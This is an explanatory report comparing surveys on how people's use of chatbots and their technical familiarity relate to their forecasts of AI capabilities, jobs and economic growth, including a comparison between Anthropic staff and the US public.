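# How personal AI use and technical familiarity shape public forecasts of AI progress

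## What surveys measure when they ask about AI use and AI's future

Polling organisations regularly ask the public how far artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, how it will affect jobs and daily life, and whether people welcome it. The answers vary widely, and familiarity with AI may be one reason. Someone who uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude every day has evidence about the technology that someone who has never used one lacks. That evidence might improve the daily user's predictions, or it might only raise their expectations or change how they feel about AI.

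Most of the evidence comes from surveys of US adults. Pollsters differ in whom they count as familiar with AI and in what they ask about the future, so surveys that seem to disagree have often measured different things.

### Four measures of familiarity

Frequency of use is the most common measure, and the results depend heavily on what counts as use. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked the same people how often they use chatbots and how often they "interact with" AI. About half said they interact with AI at least once a day. Only 24% use a chatbot that often, and about half never use one. Voice assistants, recommendation feeds and the AI summaries above search results probably explain much of the gap.

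Self-rated knowledge is what people believe they know. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 45% of adults felt they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, and another 34% chose "just some". In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable. The answer scales could account for most of the difference, since "somewhat knowledgeable" is easier to claim than "a good amount".

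Surveys can test knowledge of AI by asking questions that have a right answer. On April 7, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT and Claude). Overall, 34% answered correctly, compared with 41% of daily AI users. Daily users made up only 18% of the sample, or roughly 180 people, so the seven-point gap is about as large as the margin of error on their result. The question also tests vocabulary more than understanding.

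*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring understanding. The survey asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about "hallucination", the usual term for false or invented statements in a chatbot's output. Only 40% agreed that they knew what people mean by the word, but 68% rejected the claim that an AI system connected to the internet never makes things up, and 74% agreed that a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong. Many people evidently know the fact without knowing the term. However, the correct answer to these factual items is always the one that finds fault with AI, so a respondent who simply distrusts the technology would score well without knowing how it works.

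The fourth measure is technical occupation, meaning work in software, engineering, data or a similar field. Pollsters can record a job more reliably than a habit or a self-assessment, but a job title is weak evidence of what a particular person has done with AI. Broader job categories don't solve this problem, since Quinnipiac University found that 49% of white-collar workers use AI in their jobs.

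Different measures of familiarity with AI can classify the same person differently. Suppose Ruth runs a hospital's databases. The hospital blocks chatbots on its network, and she uses one at home perhaps twice a month. When a pollster asks how much she knows about AI, she says "just some" because she compares herself with her brother, who builds language models. She then answers every factual question correctly. Ruth is unfamiliar with AI by her use and self-rating, but familiar by her test score and occupation. If she expects AI to write most hospital software by 2030, a pollster who sorts respondents by use will record high expectations from an unfamiliar person, while one who sorts by occupation will attribute them to a familiar person.

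### How many Americans use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The newer figure comes from 5,119 interviews that Pew conducted between February 17 and 23, 2026. In that survey, 34% of adults were frequent users, if "frequent" means using a chatbot daily or several times a week.

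Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked "have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and it counted the 28% who had heard nothing as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone "do you ever use" one. The new wording should lower the count, because a person who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up could truthfully say yes in 2024 and no in 2026. Asking everyone should raise it slightly, because some people use a chatbot inside another product without recognising the word. Nobody can say exactly how much of the 16-point rise is real, but most of it probably is. When Pew asked about ChatGPT alone, in the same words from 2023 to 2025, the share who had used it rose from 18% to 23% to 34%.

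The period in the question also matters, but surveys of weekly use don't always report lower figures than Pew's, even though everyone who used AI in the past week is also someone who uses AI. Ipsos (2026), polling with Epoch AI in early March, found that 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week. Edison Research at SSRS (2026) put weekly chatbot use at 52% in February and 65% in May. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report for Elon University, also gave a figure of 65% that month.

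Ipsos (2026) listed services by name, and 31% of adults said they had used ChatGPT in the past week, while 44% told Pew that they ever use it. For this one product, the shorter period gives the smaller number, as expected. The discrepancy appears only in the totals, which suggests that it comes from the range of things people count as AI. A list of names may also remind respondents of services they would not have thought of as chatbots.

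Daily use is even harder to measure. Pew asked people "about how often" they use chatbots, and 24% chose once a day or more. Epoch AI counted days of use instead. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reported that 8% of adults used AI on at least six days a week in March 2026, and 19% in August. Pew's February figure is three times Epoch AI's March figure, though the two are only weeks apart. People may well round up when they describe a typical habit, which is harder to do when they count days.

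For the October 2026 wave, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Epoch AI replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" and ended the scale at "5 or more days". It warned that such changes may affect how people report their use. The shorter scale also means the October wave cannot extend the six-day series.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the widest definition of AI use in recent polling. It asked how often people had used "or interacted with" AI in the past month, and only 16% said never. Its fieldwork began on the same day as Pew's. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) limited the question to personal activities, while the Census Bureau survey behind USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* extended it to the whole household.

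| Source | Date | What counted as use | Period | Share counted as users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | A chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot | "Ever use" | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Any AI service | Past week | 50% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | February 2026 | Any AI chatbot | Weekly | 52% |
| USAFacts | June 2025 | AI use by anyone in the household | Past two months | 57% |
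| NORC | November 2025 | AI for personal activities | None stated | About 62% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Using or interacting with AI | Past month | About 84% |

These differences affect any comparison between users and non-users, because Pew's non-users are half the country, while Annenberg's are a small and presumably more unusual group (195 people in that wave). The direction of change can also depend on the source. When Annenberg repeated its question in June and July, mostly to the same people, the share who said "never" had risen from 16% to 21%, during months when Edison and Epoch AI recorded steep growth in AI use.

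Individuals' answers also change. In Annenberg's data, people's two answers about how often they used AI, given four months apart, had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. For how much they had heard about AI, the correlation was 0.56. Some of the movement is real change, and some is noise. Noise puts people in the wrong group, which makes the expectations of people who are familiar with AI and those who aren't look more alike than they are.

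### Four kinds of question about the future

A capability forecast predicts what AI will be able to do by some date, such as diagnose illness better than doctors by 2030. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, separates questions about the timeline and probability of advanced AI from questions about how to govern its development. General opinion polls seem to include capability forecasts less often than questions about jobs or worries.

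An impact forecast predicts how much AI will change employment, the economy or daily life. Surveys usually ask about jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found 79%. Gallup's figure is higher despite the shorter period, probably because Pew offered "not sure" as a response and 14% chose it. Neither pollster asked how many jobs would be lost, so a person who expects a slight decline gives the same answer as one who expects mass unemployment.

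A forecast of AI's capabilities does not determine a forecast of its impact. Someone can believe that AI will soon read scans better than a radiologist and still expect hospitals to employ just as many radiologists, because of the law, patients' wishes or growing demand for scans.

Valence is whether a person expects AI's effects to be good or bad, regardless of their size. In the same June survey, Pew found that 52% of adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% feel more excited than concerned. Gallup's results show that valence is separate from impact. In its survey, 79% of respondents predicted fewer jobs but only 39% said that AI does more harm than good, so at least 40% expected job losses without judging AI harmful on balance.

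Answers about whether AI is good or harmful depend on whether the survey offers a middle option. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac University had respondents choose between more good and more harm in their day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm. Some popular questions also combine whether AI's effect is good or bad with how large it is. Pew asked in February whether AI's effect on society over 20 years would be positive or negative, and 31% answered "equally positive and negative". People who expect enormous gains and enormous losses would give that answer, but so would people who expect a little of each, so it can't show whether people familiar with AI expect more change.

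Pollsters also ask whether AI is developing too quickly. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September 2026, 64% said that AI technology in the US is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, Pew found 63% for "too quickly", 2% for "too slowly" and 19% for "about the right pace". Other pollsters report similar majorities, with six in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll about the use of AI and 71% of Americans in a May survey by YouGov (2026).

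Respondents who say AI is advancing "too quickly" are comparing its pace with the pace they would like. Their answer reveals neither pace, so it should not be read as a forecast that AI will advance quickly. An engineer who expects AI to match human experts within five years may call the pace about right because she wants the medical discoveries. Her neighbour may expect chatbots to stop improving next year and still say "too quickly" because schools have not adapted to the chatbots that already exist.

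Party differences fit this reading. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly", a 22-point gap. Quinnipiac University had asked in March whether AI was moving faster than people expected, which is a comparison with their earlier forecasts rather than their wishes. The gap on that question was only seven points, 58% to 51%. The polls differ in date and method, so the contrast is suggestive at most, but it is consistent with the parties disagreeing more about how fast AI should move than about how fast it is moving.

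The near-match between AP-NORC's 64% and Pew's 63% is also partly a coincidence. In Pew's survey, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three main answers. Among people who took a position, about three-quarters chose "too quickly" in Pew's survey and about two-thirds in AP-NORC's.

### What it means for a forecast to be accurate

Only some of these answers can turn out right or wrong. Nobody can check "too quickly" or "more concerned than excited" against events. A prediction of fewer jobs by 2046 can be checked in principle, but one such answer reveals little about a person's forecasting skill. To assess that skill, researchers need many dated predictions, preferably stated as probabilities, and they look for three properties.

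Suppose it rains on three of the next ten days, and your neighbour says every morning that the chance of rain is 30%. He has good calibration, which means that his probabilities match how often the event happens. But his forecasts don't help you decide when to carry an umbrella, because he has no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

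The second neighbour says 90% on each of the three wet days and 60% on each of the seven dry ones. Her discrimination is perfect because she gave every wet day a higher number than every dry day. But her calibration is poor, and her errors are far larger on the dry days than on the wet ones, so on average she expects much more rain than falls. This tendency to err repeatedly in the same direction is called directional bias.

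Scoring formulas combine these properties into a single number, so it can be unclear which of them produced a given score. The second neighbour's bias would make her look like an excellent forecaster in a month of constant rain. Similarly, if frequent chatbot users assign a high probability to every advance that a researcher lists, they will look accurate when most of the advances arrive and inaccurate when few do. Neither result would show that they can tell which advances are coming.

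## How chatbot use relates to expected AI progress

People who use AI more seem to expect more progress from it, but the direct evidence comes from two unusual groups, AI researchers and users of the chatbot Claude. A survey of the general public found no relationship between use and forecasts, but it could probably have detected only a very large one.

Pollsters often ask the same people about their chatbot use and how much they expect AI to progress. But they tend to publish the two sets of answers separately, or to break expectations down by age, sex and party instead of by chatbot use, so there is less evidence on how the two are related than you would expect from the number of polls.

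### Claude users who hand over whole tasks

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched the Anthropic Economic Index Survey to ask a random sample of its users about AI and their work. It linked their answers to records of what they did with Claude between mid-May and early June. For each person, Anthropic randomly selected up to 20 sessions from its chat service and from Cowork and Claude Code, two products in which Claude can carry out longer tasks on its own. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, since so few would show little about a person's habits, which left about 9,700 people. Using records avoids the errors people make when they estimate their own use.

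Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today and in 12 months. They chose from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Nearly six in ten picked a higher band for next year than for today, and over 35% expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. These are capability forecasts, so they do not measure how many respondents expected to lose work to AI.

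Anthropic then compared people by how "automated" their use was. It counts a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude a task and contributes little else. That covers single instructions, such as translating a document, and short rounds of correction, such as asking for a more casual tone after Claude edits an email. A person's automation share is the proportion of their sampled conversations that are automated.

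Respondents with a higher automation share thought AI could do more of their work today and expected it to do more in a year. Anthropic found the same pattern among people who devoted a larger share of their sessions to work or to Claude Code. Anthropic plots these relationships but doesn't state their size in the text. Occupation may explain part of them, since a programmer can hand over whole tasks more easily than a manager can, and AI can already do more of a programmer's job.

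Someone can give a higher forecast for next year without expecting faster progress, because their answer for today may also be higher. In Anthropic's comparison of occupations, people in jobs more exposed to AI gave higher answers for both today and next year, but expected about as much progress as people in less exposed jobs. This was true whether Anthropic ranked jobs by how many of their tasks people already do with Claude or by how many a large language model could do in theory. To use invented numbers, a software engineer's answers might rise from 50% to 65%, and a construction manager's from 20% to 35%. The engineer's forecast is 30 points higher, but both expect 15 points of progress.

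The pattern was similar for work experience and for the wealth of a respondent's country. People with at least 15 years of experience put AI's share of their tasks about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work, but they expected it to grow by about as much. Anthropic calls expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly uniform". If that also holds for automation share, people who delegate a lot differ from other users mainly in how capable they think AI is now, and they carry that difference into their forecasts. A pollster who asked only about next year could easily mistake their high forecasts for a belief in faster progress.

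The answer bands may make the lines look more parallel than people's expectations really are. Someone who already puts AI's share at "nearly all" has no higher band to choose, so her answers can't show any further progress she expects. This affects the most exposed jobs most, so people in those jobs may expect somewhat faster progress than the chart shows.

Every respondent used Claude, so the survey compares kinds of use, not users with non-users. It doesn't really compare heavy users with light ones either. A novelist who spends six hours a day discussing a plot with Claude has a low automation share, while a shopkeeper who has it translate a couple of emails a week could have a share of 100%. The respondents were also far from typical workers. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. The figure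 of over 35% is therefore a poor guide to what the public expects.

### High forecasts and confidence about work

In Anthropic's survey, people who delegated more to AI (those with a higher automation share) were more likely to expect it to have a positive effect over the next year on each of six aspects of work: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The link was strongest for pay and for finding a new job. These people were also more likely to say that AI was raising the market value of their skills.

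These answers are consistent if people think of AI as something they direct. An analyst who expects AI to do 80% of her tasks may also expect to finish five times as many projects and earn more as a result. Her expectations about output and pay are forecasts of how much AI will affect her and whether that effect will be good for her. They depend on what her employer and competitors do as well as on what AI can do.

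The link between delegation and optimism hardly changed when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude.ai, its rough measure of enthusiasm. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not rule out a selection effect, in which hopeful people are more willing to delegate. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

By contrast, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), an earlier survey of Claude users, reported that people whose work AI had sped up the most expressed more concern about job displacement. Both findings can be true, because a person who works closely with Claude throughout a task can still save a great deal of time. She would then have a large speedup and a low automation share.

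People's answers may also depend on whose job they have in mind. In the Economic Index Survey, only 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those people attributed the risk to AI. But over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. People in the earlier survey may have been partly worried about others, which could have made them sound more anxious than answers about their own pay and prospects would suggest.

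### AI researchers who use AI every day

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) directly compare light and heavy users in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 US adults chosen to resemble the population. They asked both groups when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it experiences the world from a single point of view and can, for example, see things or feel pleasure and pain.

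This forecast is unusual in that someone could expect very rapid progress and still answer "never", because AI might do every job better than people do without feeling anything. But the forecasts include dates, and respondents also reported how often they used generative AI, on a seven-point scale from never to more than once a day.

Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. Others gave the years by which they thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. To make these answers comparable, Dreksler and colleagues calculated the year at which each respondent's probability reached 50%. They then used regression to estimate how each of several factors relates to the forecast while holding the others constant. For both the researchers and the public, these factors were age, gender, religiosity, political orientation and frequency of AI use.

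The researchers who used AI more often gave earlier dates. Of the five factors, only frequency of use had a statistically significant link to the forecast, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. For each level of use, the table shows the median year and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

| How often the researcher used generative AI | Number of researchers | Median year | Middle half of answers |
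|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2075 | 2075 |
| Once or twice, but not now | 27 | 2088 | 2034–2100 |
| Once every few months | 19 | 2055 | 2041–2100 |
| About once a month | 44 | 2050 | 2034–2100 |
| About once a week | 93 | 2050 | 2034–2100 |
| About once a day | 92 | 2048 | 2034–2098 |
| More than once a day | 151 | 2043 | 2030–2066 |

Researchers who used AI more than once a day expected it to have subjective experience within 19 years of 2024, compared with 26 years for those who used it about once a month. Most of this seven-year difference is between daily users and those who used AI more than once a day, since monthly and daily users were only two years apart. The gap between the heaviest users and those who had tried AI once or twice and stopped was 45 years, but the latter group had only 27 people, and some of them may have stopped because AI did not impress them.

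Researchers who used AI equally often also disagreed widely. Among the heaviest users, the middle half of answers ranged from 2030 to 2066, so how often a researcher uses AI only weakly predicts their forecast.

Dreksler and colleagues chart the regression coefficients but warn against taking the one for AI use at face value, because a few extreme answers distort it. Researchers who had tried AI and stopped gave a median year of 2088 but an average of 2349. In a group of 27, a single answer of 9000 would raise the average by about 250 years. Respondents who gave years could not answer "never", so some sceptics may have entered a very distant date instead. The medians are a better guide, but they do not control for other differences between the groups.

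The result is also exploratory. Dreksler and colleagues tested many outcomes against the same five factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some would be significant by chance. The regression did not control for researchers' specialisms. Researchers who build language models probably use them more than those who work on, say, computer vision, and may have other reasons to expect rapid progress.

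### No detectable link among the public

None of the five factors, including frequency of use, was significantly linked to the public's forecasts. About 750 members of the public answered the question about use, more than the number of researchers who did, so the sample was large enough by ordinary standards.

But the public's answers were extremely scattered. Among people who gave a year for 50% likelihood, the standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) was 463 years for the public and 207 for the researchers. If the 360 or so members of the public who gave a year were split into equal groups of lighter and heavier users, the groups' averages would have to differ by roughly 95 years for the difference to be statistically significant. This is only a rough guide, because the actual regression also included people who had given probabilities. Even so, the regression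 would almost certainly have missed a gap of seven years, like the one among the researchers. The result rules out an enormous link between use and forecasts among the public, but a moderate one could well exist.

In the same public sample, more frequent users did have more favourable views. They gave more support to building AI systems with subjective experience, more often opposed a ban, and were less inclined to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. But a link between use and these opinions would have been much easier to detect than an equally strong link between use and forecasts. Respondents gave their opinions on five-point scales, where no single answer can distort an average as a forecast of the year 9000 can. These results therefore don't establish that using AI changes how people feel about it but not what they forecast.

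Comparing the researchers with the public gives another reason to doubt that contact with AI leads people to forecast much earlier dates. More than half of the researchers who reported their use said they used generative AI at least once a day, at a time when only about a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot. Yet among people who gave years, both groups had a median of 2050 for 50% likelihood.

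The researchers also did not consistently rate existing systems more highly than the public did. Dreksler and colleagues defined intelligence as the capability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and 59% of the public thought AI more likely than not already had it, compared with 40% of the researchers. For the capability to perceive and be aware of the world, the figures were 25% of the public and 41% of the researchers. Researchers differ from the public in much more than their use of chatbots, and their technical training may hide any effect of daily use.

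### Polls without a breakdown by use

Rainie and Anderson report on Elon University's May 2026 poll of 1,505 US adults, in which 18% said AI already heavily influences their daily routine, 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% expected that it would never affect them significantly. These shares cover users and non-users together, but 35% of the adults polled had not used a large language model in the past week. Even if everyone who answered "never" were in that group, they would make up less than half of it, so most adults who had not used one in the past week did not rule out a significant effect on their lives.

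A breakdown by chatbot use would be hard to interpret here anyway, because someone who uses a chatbot throughout the day can truthfully say that AI heavily influences her daily routine. Frequent users would therefore be more likely to answer "already" even if they expected no further progress.

Breaking down opinion by age is a poor substitute for breaking it down by AI use. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US for the Reuters Institute in June and July 2025. It found that 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over, and that people under 35 were more optimistic about its effect on their own lives and on society. In the US, however, Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that adults under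 30 used AI more than older adults but were also more likely to expect it to have a negative effect on their own lives and on society.

Another indirect test is whether expectations rise as more people start using AI. Weekly use across the six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year, but Simon and colleagues found that views of AI's future effects barely changed overall. In 2025, 33% expected generative AI to make their own lives better and 19% expected it to make them worse, while opinion was evenly split on whether it would make society better or worse. In the US, the share who expected AI to make society better fell by six points, and the share who expected it to make society worse rose by seven.

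This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. Even if starting to use AI every week made people 20 percentage points more likely to expect good things from it, a very large effect, the 16% of the population who are new weekly users would raise overall optimism by only about three points. Simon and colleagues treat differences of two points or less as too small to interpret, and a year of bad news about AI could easily outweigh a three-point rise. The American figures show that something pushed opinion the other way, but not how using AI affected the people who took it up. The question also measures whether people expect good or bad effects, so it does not show how much change new users expect.

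*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to a question closer to a capability forecast, from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In its AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, asked representative samples of US adults how likely it was that AI would be sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences, within 100 years. The average answer was 64% in 2023, significantly higher than in 2021. The share who thought some existing AI was sentient did not change significantly. Expectations rose as chatbots reached the public, but news coverage of AI also increased, and non-users saw it too.

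The 2023 survey also asked how many years away several milestones were. Among people who did not answer "never", the median was five years for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI, but two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers generally use "AGI" for AI that is at least as capable as people across most tasks, so expecting it three years before human-level AI makes little sense. Many respondents probably did not know the terms and guessed. Such guesses add noise, which makes any real difference between users and non-users harder to find.

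The way a question is asked can affect forecasts more than how often respondents use AI. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked the American public when AI would be sentient, and the median answer was five years, or 2028. About a year later, Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience, a broader idea that also covers seeing and hearing, and the public's median was 2050. People in the later survey were more sceptical that AI would ever feel pleasure or pain than that it would have subjective experience at all, so one would expect the sentience forecast to be the later one. But Anthis and colleagues let people answer "already" or "never" and left the "never" answers out of the median, whereas Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year at which the chance reaches 50%. The 22-year gap between the two medians is about three times the gap between the forecasts of AI researchers who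 used AI monthly and those who used it several times a day.

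## What people who work in technology expect

Employees of the AI company Anthropic expect much faster AI progress than the US public does, though the two groups largely agree about what AI can already do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from surveys that asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026.

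Among Claude users in the Economic Index Survey, by contrast, people in exposed jobs rated today's AI more highly than others did but expected about as much further progress. The time horizon may explain some of the difference. Claude users made forecasts for the next 12 months, while respondents to the newer survey made them for 2030, and small disagreements about yearly progress add up over four years.

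### How Anthropic compared its staff with the public

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean-language summary of the report, describes two very different samples. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the adults through an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population on age, sex, education, income and other traits. Anthropic polled its staff internally and did not weight their answers. Employees from every department took part, so the staff figures reflect far more than the views of AI researchers.

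Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all staff answered about 2030. The public figures for 2030 therefore come from roughly 5,500 people. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

Leaving out people who said they didn't know raises the public figures somewhat. Sacher and colleagues found that 39% of adults who gave an answer expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If the share who didn't know was in the survey's usual range, 31% to 34% of all adults who saw the question expected this.

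The table combines the report's main findings with averages and growth rates from Park. The unemployment forecasts come from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news story that relays Business Insider's coverage.

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
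| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their own work hours that AI could cover by 2030 (adults with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| US unemployment in 2030 | Most workers expect about 8% or less | Most expect more than 12% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030, calculated from their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The Nobel question was one of eight about capabilities. For each task, starting with everyday emails, respondents estimated when AI could do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use AI for it. The two groups gave similar answers about the present, perhaps partly because the tasks at either end of the list leave little room for disagreement. Almost anyone who has tried a chatbot knows that it can write an email. The groups might have disagreed more about cases in the middle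 that are harder to judge, such as running a small company's accounts for a month without help.

Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. That was still 47 points below the staff's August figure.

Agreement about what AI can do now also did not extend to how much time it saves. Sacher and colleagues present the figures of 26% and 59% as evidence that staff expect larger productivity gains, but respondents were describing how long a task takes with AI now. Two people can agree that AI can draft a contract and still disagree about whether this saves ten minutes or an afternoon.

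Staff may also expect progress to speed up. The median employee thought that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model, according to IT之家. If AI can do most of the work of building its successor, progress depends less on how many researchers a company can hire. Someone who believes this has a reason to expect much more progress in the next four years than the last four would suggest, while someone who has never considered it would probably just extend the recent trend.

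### From survey answers to economic growth

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the table from each respondent's answers, so the rates are not respondents' own forecasts. They used an economic model that Anthropic had released in September, along with a website where visitors can enter their own predictions.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains its economic model using a nurse's job. A nurse does many tasks, and AI can affect each differently. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help her write discharge instructions, and it may record a patient's vital signs without her. It may also create new work, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients are most urgent. The model adds up such changes across the economy.

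Five beliefs determine the result for each person:

- which tasks AI will be able to do
- how much people will use it for those tasks
- how much it will do without supervision
- how much time it will save
- how long displaced workers will take to find a new job

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity but also pushes workers to search for jobs in other occupations. They use the model to project economic output, wages and unemployment up to 2030.

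The median answer implied annual growth of 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among staff. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. It would double in about 13 years at the public's rate and in less than four and a half years at the staff's. More than half of the staff gave answers that imply faster growth than the 15% a year in the most extreme of Anthropic's three published scenarios.

Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between the two growth rates, according to Park. Suppose, for example, that an accountant spends 20 of her 40 weekly hours on work that AI can help with. If AI halves the time this takes, she finishes the same work in 30 hours, and her output per hour rises by a third. If AI cuts the time to a quarter, she finishes in 25 hours, and her output per hour rises by 60%. Two people who agree about which tasks AI can help with but disagree about how much time it saves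 could therefore hold beliefs that imply very different rates of growth.

The largest source of the gap is a belief people can base on their own experience of using AI at work. That makes it easier to check than a prediction about Nobel prizes, but experience can mislead. Developers, for example, have misjudged how much time AI saves them.

The growth rates are less reliable than the survey answers used to calculate them. Sacher and colleagues could calculate a rate only for people who had answered every necessary question, about six in ten of the adults asked about 2030 and about eight in ten of the staff. The public's 5.4% therefore excludes adults who had no opinion on at least one of those questions, probably including many who rarely use AI.

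The model also leaves out government policy, recessions and advanced robots. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, wrote an essay with another economist that Fortune (2026) mentions as an example of doubt that growth will reach the most dramatic levels. A different model would turn the same answers into different growth rates, but the staff's answers would probably still produce much higher growth.

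### Expecting AI to do your job and expecting unemployment

Anthropic employees and the public appear to reason in the same way about jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Zhou (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that this relationship has nearly the same slope in both groups. To use invented numbers, if US workers who expect AI to do 40% of their job predict an unemployment rate two percentage points higher than those who expect 20%, Anthropic employees with the same difference in expectations would also differ by about two points in their unemployment forecasts.

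Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff predict more unemployment than the public does mainly because they expect AI to do more work, not because they hold a different theory of the labour market. If the public came to agree with staff about what AI will be able to do, it would presumably share much of their pessimism about unemployment too.

The matching slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because response habits could produce a similar pattern. Some people give high numbers on any survey question about AI, and others stay near the bottom of every scale. Both beliefs could also come from a general impression that AI is important, without people inferring one from the other. A stronger test would be to give people new evidence about what AI can do in their own job and see whether their unemployment forecasts change.

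The unemployment forecast is about the whole country, so the result does not contradict the Economic Index Survey, in which people who delegated heavily to AI were confident about their own pay and job security.

### Why Anthropic's staff expect more

Much of the gap in how much of their own jobs people expect AI to do probably comes from the kind of work they do. Many Americans work with their hands or serve customers in person, and a roofer who expects great progress in AI might still expect it to do very little of his job by 2030. IT之家 reports that within the public sample, people in mechanical trades, production and transport expected AI to do the smallest share of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expected it to do more.

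Time savings also differ between jobs. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly for their jobs. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Anthropic's staff may resemble this 9% more than they resemble the average worker.

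The type of work can't be the whole explanation, though. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people with very similar jobs often differ in whether they use it. More importantly, the Nobel question is about the same achievement for everyone. A roofer and a programmer with identical beliefs about AI should give the same answer, yet staff and the public were 52 points apart.

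Access to better tools is another possible reason. IT之家 points out that staff have larger budgets for using AI and often try models before their release. They also use AI on a scale few other workers have seen. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) worked six times as many hours as the company's employees. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of both reports, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

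This explanation fits the reported time savings well. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so enthusiasm alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But they found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees spend some of the time AI saves on supervising it, and those who compare only how long a task takes with and without AI would overlook this.

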